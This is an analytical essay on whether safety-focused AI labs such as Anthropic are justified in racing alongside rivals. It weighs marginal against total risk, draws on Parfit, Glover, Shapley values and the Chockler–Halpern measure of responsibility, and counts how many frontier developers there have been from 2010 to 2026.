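Within two years of OpenAI's founding, two of its founders were no longer sure that it would be safer than Google, as it was meant to be. In September 2017, during negotiations over a new company structure, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", a world ruled by whoever controls artificial general intelligence. But they warned that the structure under discussion could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" of the same technology, and they told Altman that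 they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Their doubts were about OpenAI's own leadership and were not caused by a change in the number of competitors.

Similar doubts surfaced at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Trying harder than other labs is some evidence of being better than them, but it may not make much difference if nobody knows how to align superintelligence.

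It also matters which replacement Anthropic is compared with. Most of Amodei's readers would trust Anthropic more than the authoritarian states he names, but its nearest replacements are other American companies, and the difference in trust there is much smaller.

A larger field does little to support the claim about research access either. Studying frontier models may well require having one, but that was equally true when there were only two or three labs. Extra developers could weaken the claim if some release models that outsiders can download and study.

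### Refusing to stop alone while asking for a general slowdown

The reasoning that supports starting a lab can also support refusing to stop one. In its June 2026 article on AI that builds its own successors, for example, Anthropic warned that a lone pause would mainly change who leads. It thought that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. It said a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. If such a system existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause when others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

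Employees across the industry addressed the same theme on 28 July in a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warn that AI research may soon be automated, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask any company to slow down now.

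The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the petition. The petition page listed 1,171 signatories at one stage, and Willison later recorded 1,324. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites an early breakdown that compares signatures with the number of staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Musk's xAI was missing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

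The number of signatories overstates how much they agreed. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, called the statement soft-pedalling. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse.

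A lab can consistently race while asking the government to slow the race, even if doing both looks hypocritical. A fisherman may believe that the fleet is overfishing and campaign for a quota, yet keep fishing because other boats would catch whatever he left. A binding quota would remove that reason. Similarly, a rule that held back every developer would undermine the claim that AI will arrive anyway, and with it the labs' argument for continuing at full speed.

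Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs as being in a situation where each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does. Anthropic's stated position is closer to the trust problem described earlier, since it expects to stop if the others do. But it also calls the incentive to cheat enormous, because whoever continued in secret could take the lead, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It therefore puts great weight on verification.

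Governments can make the labs' argument too. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A Chinese official could say the same about America. If both governments reasoned this way, the general slowdown that the companies say they would accept would never happen. Amodei proposes dealing with this in stages. Anthropic would first let in outside evaluators on its own, companies in democracies would then coordinate their pace, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

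Sceptics suspect that the labs like the idea of a general slowdown because it is unlikely to happen. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock-market listing on 1 June, published its article on pausing on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. The timing is awkward, but it doesn't show bad faith, because a lab would have released the models whether it sincerely believed it should not stop alone or merely wanted to win.

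The two would behave differently once someone offered a rule that bound everybody. The little evidence of this kind reflects poorly on OpenAI. In September, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. An audit is very different from a slowdown, and a company might have honest objections to a particular bill. But an audit law would also apply to its competitors, so the fear of falling behind by acting alone is a poor reason to oppose it.

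## The case that a crowded field also removes the reason for taking part

A lab that counts its rivals when it estimates the harm it does must also count them when it estimates the good. If a rival would soon have released an equally dangerous model, little of the harm is attributable to the lab. By the same reasoning, the lab can claim little of the benefit from publishing a defence against misuse if a rival would soon have published an equally good one. Under this symmetry argument, harm and benefit can still differ in size, but a lab needs a reason to call itself replaceable when counting one and irreplaceable when counting the other.

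The fact that an action would do little harm is not a reason to take it. If substitutes reduced both the harm and the benefit to nothing, founding the lab would be permissible but pointless. A commenter made a similar point under Krueger's *Marginal risk is BS* (2026), an essay against judging AI developers by the risk they add. The commenter wrote that nobody justifies working on advanced AI by how little risk they add, and that people do it because they think their own contribution improves the odds of a good future.

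Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has defended safety-motivated labs for years. He acknowledges that he is hardly neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and now works there. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), he argued that a careful lab need not speed AI up much if it releases nothing more advanced than other labs already have. A critic objected that staying at the frontier puts pressure on everyone else. Karnofsky replied that this effect seemed small in a field with many players, while the potential benefits seemed big. He added that he had been more negative in mid-2022, before ChatGPT made a further speed-up less important. He discounted the harm as the field filled up without applying the same discount to the benefits.

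In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he similarly imagined that everyone who shares his worries about AI stayed away from AI companies. In his scenario, other companies would take the investment and much of the talent, progress would slow only slightly, and the world would be worse off on balance. Rivals replace most of the harm and none of the benefit here, but only because the scenario removes the careful people from the whole industry. If Anthropic alone closed, many of its safety researchers could work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and some of the benefit would continue there.

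The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he writes that he feels worse about the present AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds in a footnote that one must also imagine what all of its staff would be doing instead. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, but is less sure than he would like to be.

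### Getting ahead and going slowly

The case for founding a lab usually rests on several promised benefits. The lab might get ahead and use its lead to go slowly. It might do safety research that needs frontier models, set an example, gain a voice with governments, or employ careful people who would otherwise work somewhere worse. Having more developers in the field weakens some of these benefits much more than others.

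Getting ahead is the only reason for taking part that strictly requires a lead. Karnofsky thought that a lead of several months could allow "huge amounts of automated alignment research", in which AI systems work out how to make AI safe. If that failed, the lab could use the time to produce very strong demonstrations of the danger. With more developers, any one lab is less likely to be ahead, and whoever is ahead will probably have a shorter lead. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, the leader could use up its whole lead in a single cautious pause.

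Being ahead also weakens the excuse that others would have done the same. Rivals have already built something like a follower's model and can replace it, but they can't yet replace the leader's. The leader introduces new capabilities earlier than anyone else would, so more of the resulting harm is attributable to it. Karnofsky hopes for a lead and also claims that a careful lab adds little speed, but these are consistent only if the lab keeps its best models to itself. Even then, Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a hidden lead can make rivals less willing to hold back.

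Some critics on AI safety forums accept that a lab may need to compete but want it to offset each advance. One commenter argued that Anthropic should justify every push at the frontier with substantial progress elsewhere, such as getting people to take AI risk seriously and supporting good regulation. With every model, the company would then have to renew the justification it gave at its founding. This requirement is appropriate because an advance is something no rival has yet supplied.

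Another commenter rejects even that trade, arguing that Anthropic could stay slightly behind its rivals because a model 25 per cent worse would probably not be much less profitable, and that the company should close if it couldn't survive that way. The profit estimate is a guess, and it looks weaker in a crowded field, where customers can more easily ignore a lab slightly behind ten rivals than one slightly behind two.

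A careful newcomer may also shorten a lead that someone else would have used well. *Was releasing Claude-3 net-negative?*, a forum post about an earlier generation of Anthropic's models, argues that the release probably didn't make OpenAI hurry its next release, but that OpenAI may invest less in alignment than it would have with a larger lead over Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The smaller lead matters only if OpenAI would have spent the extra time on safety, which nobody outside the company can know.

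### Research and a voice with governments

Safety research on frontier models doesn't require being first, but its attributable value depends on how few other labs would do it. Suppose that each lab has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a particular safety method this year. With three labs, the chance that a given lab finds it and the others don't is about 15 per cent. With six, it is about 5 per cent. If the other labs aren't looking, it remains 30 per cent however many there are. This benefit shrinks with the number of labs that would do the same research, which may be much smaller than the number able to do it.

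Outside researchers could also be substitutes. *What AI companies should do*, a set of proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that labs share safety research as a public good, so it helps even if another lab builds powerful AI. It also recommends giving outside safety researchers deeper access to released models. If enough labs did this, fewer researchers would need a frontier company of their own, and Anthropic's argument from research access would be much weaker.

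A lab also has less influence with governments when there are many others. When only two or three companies could build frontier models, officials who wanted to understand the models had few places to ask. Now they can ask many developers, as well as government institutes and think tanks with their own experts. An additional lab's technical knowledge is therefore less useful to them than it once was.

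Critics doubt that these labs ever spoke for the public as much as their founders promised. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that the founders of both companies presented their labs as uniquely trustworthy. In their view, each company in turn gave in to the same market incentives, and both now protect investors' interests instead of the public's. Karpf grants that Amodei probably means what he says, but argues that his proposals for pacing AI all benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants governments to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more.

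This suspicion is reasonable, but a proposal can suit Anthropic and still be good policy. A company that adopts a safeguard before its rivals will nearly always gain when the law requires it of everyone. A better test is whether the company also asks for rules that would burden it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Anthropic asks for too little. Amodei wants transparency rules first and binding ones later, yet he thinks binding rules might be necessary within a year. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT launched. If his warnings are right, it is dangerous to wait for binding rules.

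Carlsmith, too, thinks he might have pushed harder than Anthropic for regulation, though he says he doesn't know the details of its lobbying. If a lab asks for roughly what its competitors would accept anyway, it does little to change the law, even if officials listen to it carefully. But a lab that supports a strict rule could matter more in a crowded field. If nine companies tell a legislature that nobody could build AI under such a rule, the tenth can show they are wrong by supporting the rule and continuing to compete.

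### Examples and careful employees

A lab can set an example without being in the lead, even in a crowded field. It has to be successful enough for its practices to look commercially viable, and different enough for rivals to have something to copy. In the *Playbook*, Karnofsky argued that companies copy what already works elsewhere far more readily than they experiment with their own approaches to problems such as protecting a model from theft.

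Dubach divides Anthropic's founding thesis into two claims. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier, and the second is that competition over safety will push rivals to improve in a "race to the top". He thinks the first "is doing fine" but the second conflicts with what Anthropic has become. The company has to keep scaling up to stay influential, so its thesis relies on rivals copying its safeguards instead of on Anthropic slowing down. He argues that rivals have less incentive to copy those safeguards as Anthropic becomes a serious competitor for their revenue.

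The last step is doubtful. Companies often copy a competitor because it is taking their customers. If businesses choose Claude because they trust it, rivals have a reason to become more trustworthy, but if they choose it because it writes better code, rivals will work on code. Dubach also thought safety would most likely become a handicap and Anthropic would lose ground in capability to less constrained labs. That hadn't happened by September 2026, when Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race.

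A larger field does make it harder to ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Adler (2025), in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, distinguishes this from creating pressure to be safer. He calls it the "adoption problem" because every relevant developer has to adopt good enough practices. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's, which Adler considers slow for a race. Each new developer is another company that has to adopt such practices. When a single careless lab could cause the danger, the slowest lab to adopt them matters more than the average one.

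A lab can employ careful people without having a lead or being in a small field, but the value of doing so depends on where else they could work. When DeepMind was almost the only choice, a second lab gave researchers who distrusted its leaders somewhere comparable to go. A tenth lab adds much less. Gathering careful people in one company also keeps them out of others. Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community's talent, which could lead to groupthink, discourage criticism of the company and leave other institutions short of people. He joined anyway because he thought his work would be more useful there. He may be right about his own case, but if many others reason the same way, the concentration gets worse.

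### Whether harm and benefit shrink at the same rate

Defenders can accept the symmetry argument and still deny that a lab's contributions to harm and to good shrink together. A lab contributes less to the harm from a dangerous capability when a rival duplicates it, but contributes more good when a rival adopts its safety method, provided that the rival would not have found the method itself. On this reasoning, a good method is more useful in a crowded field because more labs can adopt it. A lab with a tenth of the market protects only its own customers if it keeps a safeguard to itself, but could protect ten times as many if every lab uses it.

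Karnofsky's case in the interview with Wiblin relies heavily on such spread. He describes three ways a competitive frontier company can reduce risk. It can make safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt. It can attract recruits by being responsible, which pushes rivals to compete on responsibility. It can also tell the world how its models behave, which helps even if no rival changes anything.

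He compares the first with campaigns that asked food companies to promise to sell only cage-free eggs. The promises spread quickly because they were cheap to keep, and he guesses that companies have kept about half of them, maybe more. That is a great success for hens, since each company that complies helps some of them. The precedent is less comforting for AI, because the labs that ignored a safeguard might cause a catastrophe for everyone.

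Participants in an online debate about centralising AI development disagreed over how much one responsible lab could achieve. One suggested that "one good apple saves the bunch", because a lab might share a solution to alignment, produce compelling evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking AI, or show that safe practices are commercially viable. Other labs could then no longer say that safety was impossible. A sceptic gave a shared solution a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk if it happened, but doubted that companies would give competitors such a valuable technical secret. The sceptic's equivalent estimates were 30 per cent for the evidence of power-seeking and 20 per cent for commercial viability. These are personal guesses, but the lowest is for commercial viability, the kind of example that labs can most easily set now.

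Carlsmith is also wary of any account of Anthropic's value that relies on it doing good things at a significant cost to its commercial success. More competitors raise that cost, because customers who dislike a restriction have more alternatives. The safety measures most likely to survive in a crowded field are therefore those with little commercial cost, and nobody knows whether they will be enough.

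Bad ideas can spread as well. *Was releasing Claude-3 net-negative?* mentions the argument that Anthropic's prominence could lead other labs to adopt safety research that won't work, giving them all a false sense of security. The spread of capabilities is a bigger problem for the defenders' reply. Rivals also copy a leader's training methods and product ideas, usually more eagerly, because those bring in revenue. A lab that makes a real technical advance may speed up the whole field, and the harm attributable to it grows with the number of imitators, just as its benefit does.

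The difference in rates therefore has to be measured, and can't be assumed to favour the lab. Dubach proposes comparing how quickly frontier capabilities spread with how quickly rivals adopt safety practices. He thinks the evidence up to May 2026 suggests capabilities are spreading faster, though he gives no measurements of either. Even if he is right, judging Anthropic also requires estimating how much of each kind of spread Anthropic caused.

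## The case against using other developers' conduct as the baseline

The arguments so far, for and against taking part, all judge a lab against what its rivals would do anyway. The AI researcher David Krueger objects to that comparison. In *Marginal risk is BS*, posted in April 2026, he criticises developers who ask only how much danger they add to a world where others are already building dangerous AI. This added danger is called marginal risk, and the total danger, which includes it, is called absolute risk.

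Krueger imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Its security is so poor that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic every month. The staff learn that a second laboratory is just as careless. Krueger says this obviously doesn't make their own work acceptable, and hardly anyone would disagree.

But judging by marginal risk leads to the same conclusion here. Together the two laboratories have a 1.99 per cent chance of starting at least one pandemic in a month, so closing one removes 0.99 percentage points, almost all of its own risk. The comparison excuses the laboratory only if closing it would change nothing, perhaps because its funder would pay for the same experiments at an equally careless laboratory elsewhere. Even then, most people would probably think the first laboratory was doing wrong, and Krueger's case depends on that intuition.

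He also doubts that the presence of rivals reduces a developer's marginal risk enough to matter. He counts three to ten frontier developers, so a naive calculation puts one developer's marginal risk at between a third and a tenth of the total. A reduction of that size would hardly make an unacceptable chance of human extinction acceptable. In a footnote, he concedes that the true marginal risk may be smaller still, because the harms are overdetermined and developers with similar technology tend to fail together.

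Even a much smaller figure can mean an enormous number of expected deaths when everyone is at risk. In the earlier model with three identical developers, each added only 2.88 percentage points of risk, but if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, that would amount to about 230 million expected deaths. Derek Parfit makes the general point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argues that nuclear engineers can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, because the number of victims roughly cancels out the smallness of the chance.

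Krueger adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by one point a month, the total rises by about ten points a month. A fixed limit on each company therefore allows more total risk as the field grows, and with twenty companies it would allow about twenty points a month. Only a limit on the total, divided among the companies, would avoid this.

His most important charge is that reasoning from marginal risk is "anti-cooperative". He argues that developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, but a standard that lets each of them point to the others makes the bad outcome seem normal. Under the post, he explains that he objects to the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, which some companies' written policies have moved towards, and not to any particular person's reasons for working on AI.

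### When stopping one lab changes nothing

Parfit uses a case of overdetermination to show what goes wrong when people judge each act only by the difference it makes. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Judging each act this way would imply, absurdly, that neither shooter did anything wrong, because the man would have died even if only one of them had fired.

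Three labs that are each about to build the same deadly system are in a similar position, though they don't intend to kill anyone. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would save nobody, yet everyone would live if all three stopped. By acting on these claims, the labs bring about the catastrophe, which is why Krueger's charge about cooperation is hard to dismiss.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He thought most people would not take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously in concrete cases, but that anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to challenge. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on his paper, gives the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that somebody else would take if the first person refused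 it.

In Glover's best-known case, a hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, each of whom has 100 beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for taking 100 beans, or one whole lunch. His principle of divisibility holds that when harm builds up from tiny contributions, each contribution counts as a fraction of the harm and not as zero.

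The principle applies to many everyday harms from AI. If six companies' chatbots each make online fraud slightly more common, none can excuse itself by saying nobody would notice its contribution. But the principle doesn't apply to the two gunmen, because the second bullet adds no harm at all. In such cases, Glover accepts the unwelcome conclusion that an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong.

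He does think these cases are rarer than they look, because acts have side effects. For example, a vote for a party that is sure to lose may still slow a self-reinforcing decline in its support. Someone who says closing a lab would change nothing has to rule out side effects like this as well as count the lab's competitors.

Glover is not persuaded by the popular reply "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes "that". It would be terrible if everyone built dangerous AI, but the question hardly makes sense if "that" means building AI more carefully than one's rivals, since not everyone can be more careful than everyone else.

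He also discusses the danger of telling people that acts are permissible if they make no difference, because people would use the idea to rationalise terrible behaviour. One proposed solution is to tell only a few people. AI companies can't do this because they publish their reasons for taking part, and a much less careful rival can repeat them. This supports Krueger's complaint about accepted standards, even if the excuse is true for the company that first gave it.

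### What labs do together

Parfit wanted to condemn both gunmen without claiming that either made a difference. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This group includes both gunmen but excludes Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the killing, even though the victim would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

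Under this test, a lab's responsibility can depend on what it would have done if its rivals had stopped. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does this, but wouldn't have if X hadn't poisoned the man. The smallest group is therefore X alone, and Parfit thinks Y acts rightly.

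Defenders of a safety-motivated lab would like to compare its conduct with what other developers would do in its absence. That comparison is fair if rivals had already made the catastrophe unavoidable, the lab joined only for that reason, and its joining does some good, but not if the lab would have built the same system without those rivals.

It therefore matters whether a lab promises to stop if the others do, as Anthropic has said it expects to. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes protesters who marched on AI companies' headquarters to demand that the chief executives formally promise to pause if everyone else does. A lab that sincerely makes this promise has a better claim to be like Y than one that refuses.

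However, the test fails if every lab makes the promise sincerely. If each of three labs would stop once the other two did, any two of them could prevent the catastrophe, so there are three smallest groups instead of one. Parfit admitted that his rule needed an addition for cases like this.

Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he described as very rough, he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He still thought that the gunmen together acted wrongly, but no longer thought that each of them did, if wrongness depends only on the facts. Blame depends instead on what each gunman had reason to believe. A gunman who didn't know about the other was attempting murder and is as much to blame as a successful murderer. If the two had agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because at that stage neither would have gone ahead alone. So it matters whether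 AI labs drew one another into the race.

The draft also helps with the decision to stop. Parfit describes two situations in which people could do better by all changing course. In a "flat valley", changing course alone neither helps nor hurts, so each person should do it if there is any chance that enough others will too. On a "lower peak", changing course alone makes things worse, so each person has to estimate what the others will do.

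Much of the dispute about pausing is over which of these situations the labs are in. Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up implies that a lab stopping alone would raise the risk, even if a general stop would lower it. Stopping first could still be worthwhile if the others might follow. Suppose stopping alone would add 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, while a general stop would remove 40. A lab should then stop if the chance that the others will follow is above about 2.4 per cent. If stopping alone would add 10 points, that chance would have to be above 20 per cent.

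### Dividing responsibility among the labs

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to quantify each participant's responsibility. If N is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a participant, that participant's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. For the two gunmen, N is 1, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

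Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known before acting. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. Only one marksman causes the death, but each has a tenth of the blame. Labs racing to build a deadly system are in a similar position if only the first system matters. If three labs are equally likely to finish first and the winner counts as fully responsible, each has a third of the blame for racing, even though two of them will turn out to have caused no deaths.

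People seem to judge responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to group members better than a simple test of whether each member had made a difference. The experiment does not show whether people are right to assign responsibility this way.

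The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among the people or organisations that produced it. Each one's share is the average amount it adds when they join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains that the shares always add up to the total, and that those who contribute equally get equal shares.

Supporters of the Shapley value often apply it to charity, where comparing the outcome with what would have happened without a donor can give that donor too much credit instead of too little. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) discusses two donors, Alice and Bob, who can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit. The project would produce nothing if either withdrew, so each can claim all 15 units, and their claims add up to 30. If they funded separate projects, each would produce and claim 10 units, for a total of 20. Donors who wanted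 the most credit would therefore choose the joint project, even though it does less good. The Shapley value gives each of them only 7.5 units for the joint project, so they would get more credit for funding the separate ones.

Suppose AI labs A, B and C are each about to release a system that would kill 600 people, and the same 600 would die whether one lab went ahead or all three did. If only A stops, B and C still cause the deaths, so stopping A prevents none. The same is true of stopping only B or only C. Under simple removal, each lab is therefore responsible for zero deaths, and their combined responsibility is also zero, even if all three go ahead and 600 people die.

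The Shapley value averages the deaths each lab adds over the six orders in which the labs could arrive: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Whichever lab comes first adds 600 deaths and the others add none. Each lab comes first in two of the six orders, so each lab's share is 200. Chockler and Halpern's measure also gives each lab a third, because two other labs would have to stop before the deaths depended on the one that remained.

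With six labs there are 720 possible orders, and each lab comes first in 120 of them. Each lab's share falls to 100 deaths.

| Labs | Total deaths | Deaths prevented if one lab stops | Each lab's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 0 | 200 |
| 6 | 600 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 600 | 0 | 60 |

Under the Shapley value, each lab's responsibility shrinks as the field grows, though it doesn't disappear. When the field grows from three labs to six, each of the original three becomes responsible for half as many deaths without doing anything differently. If a court divided damages this way, every lab would have a financial reason to welcome more competitors. The court could avoid this by making each lab liable for the whole amount.

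Each lab's share shrinks as more labs join because the total harm stays the same. If each lab instead killed 200 different people, six labs would cause 1,200 deaths, and both removal and the Shapley value would assign 200 to each lab. Krueger's virus laboratories are close to this case, since two of them will rarely start a pandemic in the same month.

For the three identical developers in the earlier model, removal assigns 2.88 points of risk to each, while the Shapley value assigns 29.76, about ten times as much. With six developers, the figures are about 0.02 and 15 points, which differ by a factor of several hundred. The choice of measure therefore matters more as the field grows.

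### Deciding what to do and assigning blame

Defenders of the replacement baseline reply that a decision-maker needs to know what its choice will change, and its share of the total doesn't show that. Parfit gave a clear example. Any four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and four are already willing to go. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joined, an equal share of the credit would be twenty lives, but the miners would have been saved anyway and the ten others would die. The fifth rescuer's Shapley value would also be twenty lives, which is misleading for the same reason.

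The Shapley value can also mislead a lab. In the earlier model, the safer newcomer's arrival among three rivals lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.4 points if there is no race cost. Yet the Shapley value assigns the newcomer 13.2 points of risk, mainly because some of the orders of arrival it considers put the newcomer first, in a world with no other developers. Each rival is assigned 23.9 points, so the measure does reflect the newcomer's greater care. But if the newcomer stayed out to avoid its 13.2 points, the world would be more dangerous. If rivals will behave the same way whatever a lab does, the lab should compare what happens if it enters with what happens if it stays out, and ignore its share.

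This defence is much weaker for governments. A regulator that could stop all three labs in the example would prevent all 600 deaths, so it has no reason to treat any lab's conduct as fixed. An American regulator may have to take Chinese developers' conduct as given, but not that of American ones. An American company deciding whether to stop alone can cite its American rivals, but the regulator shouldn't accept them as a reason to let it continue. Krueger is right about the standard governments should apply, even if his critics are right about a single lab's decision.

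Parfit argued in 1984 that people who do the best they can alone may still have failed to do what they should, if they could have persuaded a group to do something better together. On this view, when a lab can influence its rivals, their conduct can justify its refusal to stop alone only if it has also seriously tried to get them to stop with it.

The defenders also reply that blame for the past is a separate question from what to do now. They are right, and Chockler and Halpern's measure reflects this by deliberately leaving out intentions and alternatives. They note that President Truman was undoubtedly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision requires asking what else he could have done. Similarly, a lab with a third of the responsibility for a danger might still reduce that danger by continuing to operate.

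What rivals do may justify a lab's decision to continue, but it doesn't reduce what the lab owes afterwards to people its systems harm. Rules about blame also affect present decisions, because companies decide how careful to be partly by considering what they will have to pay for later.

Some critics reject the whole calculation and say nobody may build a technology that could cause extinction. In one online debate, a critic of Anthropic compared building it to murder, which doesn't become permissible because other people plan to kill the same victim. A defender replied that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The surgeon is a better comparison for a lab that lowers the risk, but surgeons normally have their patients' consent, and nobody has asked the public to consent to the risks of AI.

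William Saunders, who spent three years working on alignment at OpenAI, takes a position between these two in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He allows comparisons with rivals but puts a heavy burden of proof on the lab. He argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, reviewed by independent people. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, he writes, though benefits ten times as large might be. The margin allows for errors in the calculation, and he doesn't trust people who have spent years building a system to judge its dangers well.

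His margin makes a large difference to the safer newcomer with three rivals. If its arrival puts no extra pressure on them, it removes more than ten times as much risk as it adds, and might meet his margin. If the extra pressure adds 3 points of risk, the newcomer removes only 1.4 times as much as it adds and falls short, even though it would still lower the total risk.

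## How many developers have been at the frontier, 2010 to 2026

Krueger puts the number of frontier developers between three and ten. The number matters because, in the simple model with identical developers, the risk each one adds is more than a hundred times smaller with six developers than with three. Nobody keeps an agreed list, and different counting rules give very different totals, even for the same year.

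### Developers that say they are building general AI

The oldest counts classify projects by their stated goals. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, then repeated the survey with two colleagues. Their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries.

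Almost all of the apparent 60 per cent growth between 2017 and 2020 came from better searching. When the researchers applied their new methods to 2017, they found 70 projects instead of 45. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020, and 15 others had joined them, for a total of 72.

A project counted as active if it had published anything, even a blog post, in the previous three years. The total for 2020 therefore covers 2018 to 2020 and could include a project that closed in 2019. It is also a lower bound, because the researchers searched mainly in English and used only public information.

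Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, unless they said they were aiming at AGI, because including them all would have made the survey unmanageable. The rule works poorly now that all the leading models are built with deep learning. The largest project in the survey was more than 100 times the size of the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne.

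The researchers counted projects partly because Armstrong and colleagues had found that more teams mean more danger in their model. But all the teams in that model draw their skill from the same range, so each has a real chance of winning. Most of the 72 projects had no such chance, so n = 72 would be the wrong value to use in the formula.

### Developers that have trained a very large model

A second rule counts developers that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act uses this threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Training at this scale costs tens of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass the threshold, in March 2023. The rule therefore gives a count of zero for every earlier year, even though some developers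 were at the frontier in 2021.

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from twelve developers. Seven of the developers were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection) and three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now Z.ai). The other two were Mistral, in France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of the 33 models.

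Epoch's researchers began with companies known to own or rent enough chips, then searched public rankings, including Chinese ones, for other models that scored about as well. Many developers don't disclose how much computing power they use, so the researchers estimated it from test scores for some of their models. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tried it on models with known figures. They thought another 22 models fell below the threshold but couldn't rule them out.

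This kind of count misses developers that achieve strong results with few resources. DeepSeek isn't among the twelve, though its releases in early 2025 alarmed American labs more than anything from Aramco or Inflection.

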